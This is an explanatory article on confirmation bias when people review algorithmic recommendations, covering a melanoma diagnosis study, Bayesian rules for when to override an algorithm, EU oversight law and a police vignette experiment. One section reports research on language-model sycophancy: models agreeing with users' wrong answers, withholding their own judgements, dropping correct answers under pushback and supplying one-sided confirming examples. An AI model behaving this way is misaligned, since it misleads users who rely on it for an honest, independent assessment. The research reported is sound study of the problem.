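# Confirmation bias in human review of algorithmic decisions

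## Human review of algorithmic outputs and the biases that affect it

Many organisations let an algorithm recommend a decision and have a person make the final one. A caseworker sees a risk score before deciding whether to investigate a family. A radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious patch. The reviewer is the person who sees the output and decides whether to accept it, and an override, or veto, is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve its output, or can change it, before it takes effect. Hospitals and legislators count on that person to catch the algorithm's mistakes. How well this works depends partly on what the reviewer already believes. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, reading and weighing evidence in ways that favour an existing belief.

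In one medical example, a clinician examines a dark spot on someone's skin and must decide whether it is a melanoma, which is a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The clinician diagnoses a mole. Weeks later, the clinician sees the same lesion again, now with an artificial intelligence (AI) system's diagnosis, also a mole, and an explanation in dermatologists' terms. The clinician can keep or change the first diagnosis, and this second decision is final. If the spot is in fact a melanoma and the clinician keeps the first diagnosis, the wrong diagnosis becomes final with the AI's agreement.

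Researchers at the German Cancer Research Center put 109 clinicians through these steps. In *Reply to*, their answer to a critique of that study, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) sort 1,508 of the diagnoses by whether the clinician and the AI were right at each stage. In 150 of them, the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first, and in 131 of these the clinician kept the wrong answer.

### Forms of review

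The simplest form of review is accepting or rejecting a single answer, as in the melanoma study. If the output is a number, such as a risk score, the reviewer may be allowed to change it, in which case an override has a size as well as a direction. If the output is a ranked list, as in recruitment, the reviewer picks from it without having to openly reject anything, and an applicant ranked sixtieth goes unread.

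Some hospital software also flags the scans most likely to show something serious so that radiologists read those first, though a person still reads every scan. Interviewees in Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance for the English health service, warned that staff under pressure might come to treat a missing flag as a sign of low risk.

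The AI's output can be on the screen from the start, or it can appear only after the reviewer has recorded an answer, a procedure known as judgement-first review. Health Education England treats the AI-first order as conventional and warns that reviewers who see a plausible answer early may stop looking for evidence against it. With judgement-first review, reviewers who have already committed to an answer may instead dismiss the AI's. Trials are needed to establish whether judgement-first review improves decisions.

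Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI. In 20 of them, participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, largely because researchers cannot measure a change of mind without a first answer to compare. Laboratory research therefore covers judgement-first review much better than AI-first review, in which the reviewer may never form a full opinion to defend.

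### Confirmation bias, with and without an algorithm

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to a belief, an expectation or a working hypothesis. People mostly do this unwittingly. Unlike a defence lawyer who knowingly collects only the evidence for acquittal, they think they are weighing the evidence fairly. They test hypotheses in a one-sided way even when they have no interest in the result, so the bias can affect the many reviewers who have no personal stake in the cases they review.

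Confirmation bias affects how people search for, interpret and remember information. The psychologist Peter Wason's number puzzle is the classic demonstration of the bias in search. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule by proposing other triplets and being told whether each one fit. They typically guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed more successive even numbers. If the rule was "any increasing numbers", all of these triplets fit it, so none could reveal the mistake.

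Nickerson illustrates biased interpretation with an experiment by Darley and Gross in which everyone watched the same video of a child taking an academic test. Viewers who believed that the child came from a well-off home rated her performance above grade level, while those who believed that she came from a poor one rated it below. In work by Deanna Kuhn, participants remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. Nickerson's definition covers only seeking and interpreting evidence, but FORRT's *Confirmation bias*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, adds recall. The bias can therefore affect which documents a reviewer opens, how they read an ambiguous entry, or how often they remember the software being wrong.

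What makes a piece of evidence informative is a ratio. Write H for the reviewer's hypothesis and D for the evidence:

P(D | H) / P(D | not H)

The top of the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing evidence D if hypothesis H is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing D if H is false. A ratio well above 1 supports H, a ratio well below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 does neither. Nickerson reports that people often attend only to the top. They ask whether they would expect to see the evidence if they were right, but forget to ask whether they would also see it if they were wrong.

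Experienced professionals also favor confirming information when no algorithm is involved. Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024) recruited 149 licensed American psychologists, with an average of 18 years' practice, for *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists’ Diagnostic Reasoning*. Each read a roughly 300-word description of a man whose symptoms could fit either antisocial personality disorder or alcohol use disorder. They ranked four possible diagnoses, then chose which of two questions they would want answered first to test their top choice. One question concerned a criterion for that diagnosis, and the other asked whether a rival disorder could explain the symptoms. Of the 141 who chose a question, 130 (92%) chose the one about a criterion for their top diagnosis.

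A second study gave 131 other psychologists three such choices in a row, and 90% chose confirmation the first time, 84% the second and 77% the third. In the first study, each additional correct answer on a three-question test of reflective thinking was associated with roughly half the odds of choosing the confirming question (odds ratio 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.95).

These percentages measure which of two questions psychologists preferred to ask. They are not misdiagnosis rates, because the symptoms fitted both disorders and there was no single correct diagnosis. The confirming question is also reasonable. Asking whether Mr. G has violated others' rights since the age of 15 follows the diagnostic manual, and a "no" would be strong evidence against the diagnosis. Neal and colleagues designed the rival question to be more informative, since a "yes" might immediately show that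 the psychologist was considering the wrong disorder. But the two disorders can occur together, so even a "yes" would not rule out the first. The safer conclusion is that experienced diagnosticians seldom look first for reasons they might be wrong.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias means following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice more readily than equally good advice from a human. Neither depends on the content of the advice, so a clinician with a strong automation bias would accept a diagnosis of melanoma as readily as one of a mole. Confirmation bias does depend on content, because the reviewer accepts congruent advice, which matches the reviewer's own judgement, with little scrutiny and resists incongruent advice, which contradicts it. Selective adherence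 also depends on content, but the reviewer follows advice that matches a stereotype about the person concerned. For example, a reviewer might follow a high risk score for a member of one ethnic group and question the same score for a member of another.

Sources use "confirmation bias" inconsistently. Health Education England uses it only for uncritically accepting AI advice that agrees with the clinician, and calls dismissing advice that disagrees "rejection bias". Rosenbacke's (2025) doctoral thesis on physicians, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, similarly distinguishes commitment bias, clinging to a wrong first answer, from confirmation bias, failing to look further once the AI has agreed with that answer. Raees and Papangelis list confirmation bias among the results of deferring to technology, which is close to what most writers call automation bias. Under Nickerson's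 broader definition, which is more useful for studying review, uncritically accepting agreement and resisting disagreement are the same bias, because both protect a belief the reviewer already held.

Researchers can rarely tell from a single decision which bias produced it. A clinician who judged a skin lesion to be a mole and kept that diagnosis after the AI agreed may have been protecting a first impression (confirmation bias) or trusting the machine (automation bias). To separate the two, researchers have to vary whether the advice fits the reviewer's belief while holding the quality of the advice constant.

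A prior belief may be about the case, like the psychologists' first diagnosis of Mr. G. It may also be about the group a person belongs to. Darley and Gross's viewers, for example, interpreted a child's test performance according to an assumption about social class. Beliefs about groups contribute to selective adherence. Other prior beliefs are about AI, and these contribute to automation bias and algorithm aversion. Health Education England reports that in fast-moving settings such as emergency triage, clinicians tend to be strongly for or against AI.

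The beliefs can conflict. Suppose a caseworker trusts the software, thinks well of a particular family and thinks badly of their neighbourhood. If the caseworker accepts a high risk score for that family, trust in the software or the low opinion of the neighbourhood could explain it.

### The grid of errors

A reviewed decision falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the reviewer's first answer was right and whether the algorithm's was. Rosenbacke named the errors in three of these categories, and Wies and colleagues named the error in the fourth. The counts below come from the melanoma study.

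| | Reviewer's first answer right | Reviewer's first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm right** | True confirmation error: the reviewer switches to a wrong answer (58 of 853 cases) | True conflict error: the reviewer keeps the wrong answer (160 of 359) |
| **Algorithm wrong** | False conflict error: the reviewer gives up the right answer (64 of 146) | False confirmation error: the reviewer keeps the wrong answer (131 of 150) |

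"Conflict" and "confirmation" indicate whether the reviewer's and the algorithm's answers differed or matched, and "true" and "false" indicate whether the algorithm was right. Each of the four combinations has a good outcome as well as a bad one, which makes eight outcomes. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of lung-cancer doctors, uses the same eight. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the reviewer and the algorithm are both wrong, they must have made the same mistake. With more than two, they can make different mistakes, and only a shared mistake counts as false confirmation.

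The true confirmation error seems odd because the clinician abandons a correct answer after the AI confirms it. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have led clinicians to change their answers. Clinicians may also have been inconsistent between readings, which were at least two weeks apart, and this could explain some of the changes in the other cells too.

The clinicians had good reason to be reassured when the AI agreed with them. It gave the same answer in 85% of the cases where the clinician was initially right and 29% of those where the clinician was initially wrong. Agreement was thus about 2.9 times as likely when the clinician was right, and it raised the chance that the first diagnosis was correct from 66% to 85%. In the other 15% of agreements, both were wrong, and nothing in the review prompts a second look. If the clinicians' errors had been unrelated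 to the AI's, both would have been wrong about 100 times. They were both wrong 150 times, presumably because some lesions are hard for everyone.

### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

The acceptance rate, the share of outputs that reviewers let stand, is the easiest figure to collect about a review process, but it does not show how often reviewers were right to accept or override an output. In the melanoma data, the final diagnosis matched the AI's in 1,189 of 1,508 cases, or 79%, but 195 of those matching diagnoses were wrong. Of the 319 overrides, 101 were right and 218 were wrong.

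Reviewers who agree with an AI more often can even be the ones who defer to it less. Wies and colleagues used the AI's own accuracy as the threshold to separate the 15 best clinicians from the 20 weakest. Without AI advice, the best clinicians gave the same answer as the AI in 81% of cases and the weakest in 53%. With the advice, agreement rose to 86% among the best and 71% among the weakest, increases of about 5 and 18 percentage points.

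Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used a more precise measure, relative AI reliance. This is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who starts out right keeps their answer despite wrong advice. The melanoma clinicians scored 55% on the first measure and 56% on the second. Someone who always deferred to the AI would score 100% and 0%, so the two measures together distinguish deference from judgement. Both leave out every case in which the person and the AI initially agreed, so they miss false confirmations, which made up 131 of the 413 final errors in the melanoma study.

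All these measures need a recorded first answer and a known correct answer. Many workplaces have neither. An employer, for example, doesn't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Even when both are available, the measures don't show why reviewers kept or changed their answers. The melanoma clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 505 cases and switched to its answer in 263 of them, although it was right in 359. Stubbornness could explain this, but so could reasonable caution about an AI whose track record they did not know. Whether it is irrational to discount an AI's disagreement depends on what the reviewer has grounds to believe about the AI.

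### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for recruitment, public benefits and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text consolidated to July 2026, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

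Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention confirmation bias. Training that follows its wording would warn reviewers about trusting the machine too much, but it need not warn them about rejecting good advice because it contradicts their own view. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

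Article 26, *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, nonetheless finds that the Act focuses too much on providers to deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias.

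None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. For some of those products, the Commission may limit the oversight requirements where existing product law gives equal or better protection. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

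Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, are express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Where an exception applies, there must be safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention.

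The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate reform package. A draft compromise in the Council appears to have removed those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reported that as of August 2026 the European Parliament had yet to take a position and the existing rules remained in force.

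Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision in which a person takes a real part falls outside it. The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR defines such decisions in Article 22A, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

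## Theory: when discounting advice that disagrees is a mistake

To judge whether a reviewer was reasonable to keep an answer that the algorithm contradicted, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided by weighing the disagreement correctly. This benchmark depends on how often the reviewer and the algorithm are each right.

### The benchmark for a yes-or-no case

Take a question with two possible answers, such as melanoma or mole. The reviewer is right with probability p and the algorithm with probability a. Their errors are independent, so the algorithm is no more likely to be wrong on the cases that the reviewer gets wrong than on any others. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The reviewer alone is right with probability p(1 − a), and the algorithm alone is right with probability (1 − p)a. Once they have disagreed, the chance that the reviewer's answer is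 right is therefore

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

When a reviewer and an algorithm disagree, the probability that the reviewer is right is above one half only if p(1 − a) is larger than (1 − p)a, where p is the reviewer's probability of being right and a is the algorithm's. This simplifies to p > a. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer should override the algorithm only when the reviewer is more likely to be right.

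Suppose a reviewer is right in 80 cases out of 100. If the algorithm is right in 90, the two would disagree in 26 cases and the reviewer would be right in 8 of them (31%), so the reviewer should defer to the algorithm. If the algorithm is right in 70, they would disagree in 38 cases and the reviewer would be right in 24 of them (63%), so deferring would be a mistake. The table shows the probability that this reviewer's first answer is right, given the algorithm's answer.

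| Algorithm's accuracy | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 31% |
| 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |

The correct change in a reviewer's confidence can be much larger after disagreement than after agreement. With the 90%-accurate algorithm, agreement should raise the reviewer's confidence by 17 percentage points and disagreement should lower it by 49, because disagreements are much rarer. A reviewer who changed their confidence by the same amount in both cases would underreact to disagreement.

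The rule that p must exceed a holds even if the errors are not independent. Cases that the reviewer and the algorithm both get right add equally to p and a, so any gap between the two must come from cases that only one of them gets right. Only the exact percentages depend on independence. In the melanoma study, the clinicians were initially right 66.2% of the time and the AI 80.4%. From these figures, the formula predicts that clinicians who disagreed with the AI would be right 32% of the time. They were right 29% of the time (146 of 505).

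These are averages, though, and a clinician who is right 66% of the time overall will be surer of some lesions than others. A clinician who is right about 95% of lesions like the one at hand should override an algorithm that is right about 90% of them, and would be right in about 68% of those disagreements. The harm from each kind of error matters too. If the clinician suspects a melanoma, the AI classifies the lesion as a mole and the chance of melanoma is 31%, a biopsy is still sensible even though the clinician is probably wrong.

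### What a disagreement reveals about the algorithm

The benchmark assumes that the reviewer knows how accurate the algorithm is. Many reviewers don't, and for them each disagreement is also evidence about the algorithm. Imagine that the same 80% reviewer thinks the algorithm is equally likely to be good (accuracy 0.9) or useless (0.5, no better than a coin toss). A good algorithm would agree with this reviewer 74% of the time, and a useless one 50% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

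- after an agreement, the chance that the algorithm is good is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) = 0.60
- after a disagreement, it is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) = 0.34

Disagreements on three consecutive cases would lower the probability that the algorithm is the good one to 0.12. The reviewer is reasoning properly in lowering it this far, even without learning the correct answer to any of the cases. Keeping the first answer after the first disagreement is also correct, because the algorithm's expected accuracy before that case was 0.7, halfway between 0.9 and 0.5, which gives the reviewer a 63% chance of being right once the two disagree. If the algorithm is the good one, the reviewer will usually be wrong in such a disagreement, but had no way of knowing that.

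Scientists judge evidence in much the same way. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) studied advanced graduate students in the sciences and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and among the students the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. Koehler's Bayesian analysis found that judging evidence this way may be defensible. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) report experiments in which people revised their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was, without being prompted to do so.

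Discounting advice that disagrees rewards sources for agreeing. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, model consumers who are unsure how good a news outlet is and so think better of it when its reports fit their expectations. Outlets then slant their reports towards what their customers already believe, even though this can leave everyone worse off. A software vendor would face the same incentive if its customers judged a tool by how often it agreed with their staff. In the model, outlets slant their reports less when consumers receive independent evidence about what is true.

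The reason a reviewer distrusts the algorithm also matters. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* treats a source's bias and its lack of expertise separately. A caseworker who thinks a tool exaggerates risk should discount its high scores but take its low ones more seriously than usual. One who thinks the tool is inaccurate but not biased should discount both.

Distrust of an algorithm can justify ignoring its disagreement, but it can rarely justify becoming more confident in response. As the last row of the table shows, a contradiction from a useless algorithm should leave the reviewer's confidence unchanged. For a single yes-or-no answer, becoming more confident after a contradiction makes sense only if the reviewer thinks the algorithm is wrong more often than right.

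### Overconfidence and misread evidence

A reviewer who applies the benchmark correctly can still make the wrong choice if they misjudge their own accuracy. For example, a reviewer may believe they are 80% accurate when they are really 60% accurate, while the algorithm is 70% accurate. By the reviewer's estimate, their first answer has a 63% chance of being right when the algorithm disagrees, so they keep it. In fact, the reviewer and the algorithm disagree in 46 cases out of 100, and the reviewer is right in 18 of them, or 39%. Always keeping the first answer produces ten more errors per 100 cases than always switching to the algorithm's answer.

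Overconfidence also distorts what the reviewer learns about the algorithm. If the same reviewer works with a good algorithm, one that is 90% accurate, the two will agree in only about 58 cases out of 100, because the reviewer is so often wrong. But the reviewer expects about 74 agreements with a good algorithm and 50 with a useless one, and 58 is closer to what a useless one would produce. After those 100 cases, a reviewer who started out undecided would put the chance that the algorithm is good at less than 1%. Further experience strengthens the mistake unless someone tells the reviewer what the correct answers were.

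So far the reviewer has read all evidence correctly, but *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who sometimes misreads it. The person first considers two hypotheses, A and B, equally likely, and then receives a series of signals. Each signal has the same probability, above one half, of pointing to the true hypothesis. The person always reads a signal correctly if it fits their current belief, but if it contradicts that belief, they misread it as support with probability q. They don't know they do this, and they otherwise update their beliefs perfectly.

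Suppose the signals are right 75% of the time and q is 0.5. The first signal favours A, and the person then perceives two more signals for A. Three correctly read signals would make the odds 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, so the person is 96% sure of A. But someone who already believes A perceives support for A with probability 0.875 if A is true and 0.625 if B is true, so each perceived signal for A after the first multiplies the odds by only 0.875 / 0.625 = 1.4. The correct odds are 3 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 5.9 to 1, which makes A 85% likely.

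Because the figure of 0.625 is above one half, a person who has settled on the wrong hypothesis will mostly perceive evidence in its favour, and more evidence can entrench the error. This happens whenever q is greater than 1 − 1/(2s), where s is the accuracy of the signals. With signals that are right 75% of the time, the threshold is one third. At q = 0.5, the person then has about a 13% chance of ending up certain of the wrong hypothesis, even with unlimited evidence. If the signals are right only 60% of the time, that chance is 34%.

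The bias does more harm when a person starts with a wrong belief. In one of Rabin and Schrag's examples, a person begins 60% confident in the wrong hypothesis, receives signals that are right about 55% of the time, and misreads a third of those that contradict it. This person has a 79% chance of never abandoning the error. The example only illustrates how the bias could work, because the misreading rate, q, is assumed and was not measured in reviewers. In the model, the hypothesis that a biased person favours is still, on average, more likely to be true than false.

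In algorithmic review, the reviewer's first look at the file can act as the first signal, and the algorithm's output as a later one. A middling risk score or a long written explanation is probably easier to misread than a yes-or-no label. A one-word output of "mole", for example, is hard to misread as "melanoma". Rabin and Schrag make a similar point about teachers, who can read an unclear exam answer as creative or stupid depending on their opinion of the student, but have less freedom with multiple-choice answers. Rabin and Schrag's model can also describe beliefs about the software itself. A reviewer who decides early that a tool is poor may attribute half of its later successes to luck.

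### When agreement is worth less than it seems

If two independent judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, both will be right in 64 cases out of 100 and both wrong in 4. When they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. If their errors coincide completely, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so the second opinion adds nothing. If their errors partly overlap, so that both are wrong in 10 cases out of 100, they are right 88% of the time when they agree.

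When a reviewer and an algorithm make the same errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The reviewer therefore can't detect shared errors by noticing how often the algorithm agrees. Errors can be shared because some cases are hard for both, or because developers may have trained the algorithm on decisions by people who make the same mistakes as the reviewer. In the melanoma study, 85% of the agreements were right, compared with the 89% that would have been right if the errors had been independent.

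A large language model can also share a reviewer's error because the reviewer has told it their view. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a 2025 measurement by Wang and colleagues. When a user made a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" and X was wrong, models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

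Such agreement is weak evidence that the user is right. Even if a model always agreed with users who were right, its agreement would be only about 1.6 times (1 / 0.637) as likely when the user was right as when the user was wrong. With that likelihood ratio, agreement would raise the confidence of a reviewer who is right 80% of the time to 86% at most. Agreement from an independent algorithm with 90% accuracy would raise it to 97%. The rates may differ for newer models and for professional cases.

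A model often agrees with a reviewer without assessing the case independently. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a stated opinion enters a model's processing early and biases which answer it retrieves. When they disabled a small set of the components that carry the opinion, sycophancy fell substantially and factual accuracy stayed largely intact. The effect extends to matters of judgement. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models and found that models which judged a user's action wrong in an independent evaluation often withheld that judgement when answering the user. A reviewer who wants an independent opinion should therefore ask for the model's before revealing their own.

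Arguing with the model carries a similar risk, because the model may give up a correct answer and falsely confirm the reviewer's mistake. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the term "regressive sycophancy" for the rate at which models abandon a correct answer for an incorrect one after a user pushes back.

Even a user with no confirmation bias can be misled. Batista and Griffiths model a perfectly Bayesian user who tells a chatbot their current hypothesis and asks for more evidence. The user's beliefs converge on the truth if the chatbot draws its examples from the real world. But if it draws examples that fit the hypothesis, and the user takes them for independent evidence, the user grows steadily more confident in that hypothesis. The average belief across many such users does not change during the conversation, so they become more certain without getting closer to the truth.

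An experiment tested this with a version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 puzzle in which the hidden rule was "all three numbers are even". Each of the 557 participants stated a hypothesis in three rounds and received a new triplet from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 between rounds. Of those who saw random even triplets, 29.5% found the rule. With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% did, close to the 8.4% among people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their hypothesis. The default behaviour also inflated confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic prompting. A five-minute number game is very different from a medical or welfare decision, but the experiment shows that a chatbot can produce one-sided evidence without anyone asking it to.

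### The dispute over whether this is bias

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment the same two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Afterwards the supporters reported being more in favour of the death penalty and the opponents less. Psychologists have long taken this result as strong evidence that people process evidence irrationally.

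*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that ideal reasoners could also move further apart after seeing the same evidence. In its simplest example, two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has, and the same high cholesterol result makes each more confident in their own diagnosis. This can be rational if high cholesterol suggests one disease in patients with low blood sugar and the other in patients with high blood sugar, and the doctors hold different beliefs about this patient's blood sugar. If the test result depended only on the disease, and the doctors agreed on how, it would have to move both toward the same diagnosis.

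For the death penalty experiment, the extra factor could be what experts believe. Jern and colleagues assume that studies usually reach the right result if the expert consensus is right, but that researchers' bias makes either result equally likely if it is wrong. Consider a supporter who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and 80% sure that most experts disagree. To this person, biased researchers might have produced the negative study even if the death penalty does deter crime, while the positive study reached its result despite their bias. With the paper's figures, reading both studies should raise the supporter's confidence in deterrence from 80% to 88%. An opponent with mirror-image beliefs should go from 20% to 12%.

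Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out that the students reasoned this way. Their model predicts that supporters who read the negative study second would become less convinced by it, but they became slightly more convinced. The original paper reported no measure of variance, so this may have been chance.

In *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, Hahn and Harris (2014) argue that most research on motivated reasoning has not established bias at all. In their view, to establish bias, researchers must show that judgements deviate from the truth on average across a broad range of cases, that the deviation reduces accuracy, and that some available procedure would do better. They also point out that distrusting sources that contradict one's beliefs can work well overall. In a simulation by the philosopher Erik Olsson, Bayesian agents learned from the world and from each other,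 and judged each other's reliability by their reports. Most converged on the truth, though some ended up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagreed.

Olsson's simulation is less reassuring for algorithmic review because its agents received information from the world as well as from each other, while many reviewers never find out whether they were right. Without that feedback, the overconfident reviewer described earlier becomes almost certain that a good algorithm is useless.

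The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a different difficulty in *Rational Polarization*. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's current opinion must match their best estimate of their later rational opinion. If reviewers can predict that studying a file further will leave them surer of their first answer, they should be surer already. These assumptions therefore make predictable polarization irrational, whatever people's background beliefs. Dorst concludes that the assumptions are wrong and that people who polarize predictably may be reasoning well.

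Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that people may properly judge a study's quality by what they already believe. According to Rabin and Schrag, Lord and his colleagues located the error in the next step, treating that judgement as further support for the belief. This distinction seems the most useful one for algorithmic review. A caseworker who has good reason to think that a family is safe may reasonably suspect that a high risk score is an error. But dismissing the score provides no new evidence that the family is safe, and a caseworker who becomes surer as a result is treating the original belief as evidence for itself.

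### What an experiment has to measure

Researchers can't tell bias from rational discounting using only each reviewer's first answer and the correct answer. They also need to know how confident the reviewer was in the first answer, how accurate the algorithm is on the same cases, how accurate the reviewer thinks it is, and how often the reviewer and the algorithm make the same mistake.

With these figures, researchers can calculate the benchmark twice, once from the reviewer's beliefs and once from the true accuracies. A reviewer who is 80% sure, believes the algorithm is 90% accurate and still keeps the first answer is ignoring their own estimates. Unless one kind of error is worse than the other, that is good evidence of confirmation bias. A reviewer who is 80% sure and believes the algorithm is 70% accurate is consistent in keeping the answer. If that reviewer is usually wrong, their estimates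 are at fault, and feedback on past cases might correct them. Asking for confidence again after the advice would reveal double counting, because contradictory advice should not make a reviewer more confident unless they think the algorithm is usually wrong.

Ideally, researchers would also assign the initial belief at random, because supporters and opponents of the death penalty may differ in more than their opinion, including in how they read studies. Darley and Gross randomly chose which viewers were led to believe that a child came from a well-off home. As Rabin and Schrag recount, viewers who saw only her background placed her reading level 0.39 of a school grade higher if they thought she was well off. Among viewers who also watched her take a test, the gap was 0.96, because their belief changed how they interpreted the same performance.

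Finally, the cases need to include some where the reviewer is more accurate than the algorithm and some where the reverse is true. Otherwise, a reviewer who overrides the algorithm every time looks stubborn or wise depending on whether the algorithm is always better or always worse.

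## Vignette experiments: advice that fits or contradicts professional judgement

A vignette is a short description of an invented case. In a typical vignette experiment on AI advice, professionals read the case, receive a recommendation that the researchers wrote but presented as an AI system's, rate how much they trust it and decide what to do. The researchers choose at random who gets advice that fits professional judgement and who gets advice that contradicts it. Records of real decisions don't allow such a clean comparison, because an algorithm probably contradicts reviewers most often on difficult or unusual cases, which they may handle differently whatever the algorithm recommends.

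To tell whether advice is congruent with a participant's judgement, researchers need to know what that judgement is. They can ask each participant for an answer before showing the advice, or they can interview other members of the profession and assume that participants would judge the case in the same way. Interviewing others avoids making participants commit to an answer that they might then defend, but researchers will mislabel the advice for any participant who disagrees with their colleagues.

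### Police officers and a fleeing offender

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) ran an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three crime reports and had to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, similar to one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended waiting at one of two locations. In one report, two people had robbed a cash machine and fled in a fast car. Officers interviewed beforehand had said that such robbers almost always take the motorway, so advice to wait near the motorway counted as congruent and advice to wait at the other location as incongruent.

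Some officers also saw a reason for the advice, which was either that robbery suspects often flee towards the motorway or that choosing the other location would keep the suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town. The officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 (none) to 7 (complete) and chose a location. Together they completed 294 vignettes.

| Mean trust (number of vignettes) | No explanation | Explanation |
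|---|---|---|
| Congruent advice | 5.26 (56) | 5.25 (76) |
| Incongruent advice | 4.73 (72) | 4.98 (90) |

Officers trusted congruent advice more than incongruent advice, by 0.38 points in a model that allowed for several answers from the same person (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings. Mean trust was above the scale's midpoint of 4 even for unexplained incongruent advice, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they write that officers "only trust" advice that confirms what they already thought.

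Explanations had no statistically significant effect. The estimated effect was 0.13 points, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.40, so it could still be as large as the effect of congruence. The gap between congruent and incongruent advice was 0.53 points without an explanation and 0.27 with one, but chance could easily account for this difference (p = 0.42). Among officers who saw no explanation, those with congruent advice reported more trust in technology generally (5.60 against 5.03), which may have widened their gap. Selten and colleagues consider this imbalance too small to matter much and suggest that the advice itself may have caused it.

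The incongruent advice may not have contradicted many of the officers. The researchers asked them how well the advice matched their own professional judgement, again on a seven-point scale. The published figures imply averages of about 5.2 for congruent advice and 4.2 for incongruent advice, so even the incongruent advice was rated slightly on the side of agreement. An officer who would have avoided the motorway anyway still counted as receiving incongruent advice when the AI recommended the other location. Such mislabelling would shrink the measured gap in trust, so contradicting an officer's own view may reduce trust in the AI by more than 0.38 points.

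The experiment provides less evidence about what officers did. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow congruent advice, but they did not report how often officers followed each kind of advice. They tested whether congruence raised trust and whether officers with more trust followed the advice more often. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the advice. At that rate, the difference in trust between incongruent and congruent advice would raise the chance of following it only from about 57% to 59%. Congruence could also affect the choice without affecting trust, since an officer who already favours the motorway will go there when the AI recommends it.

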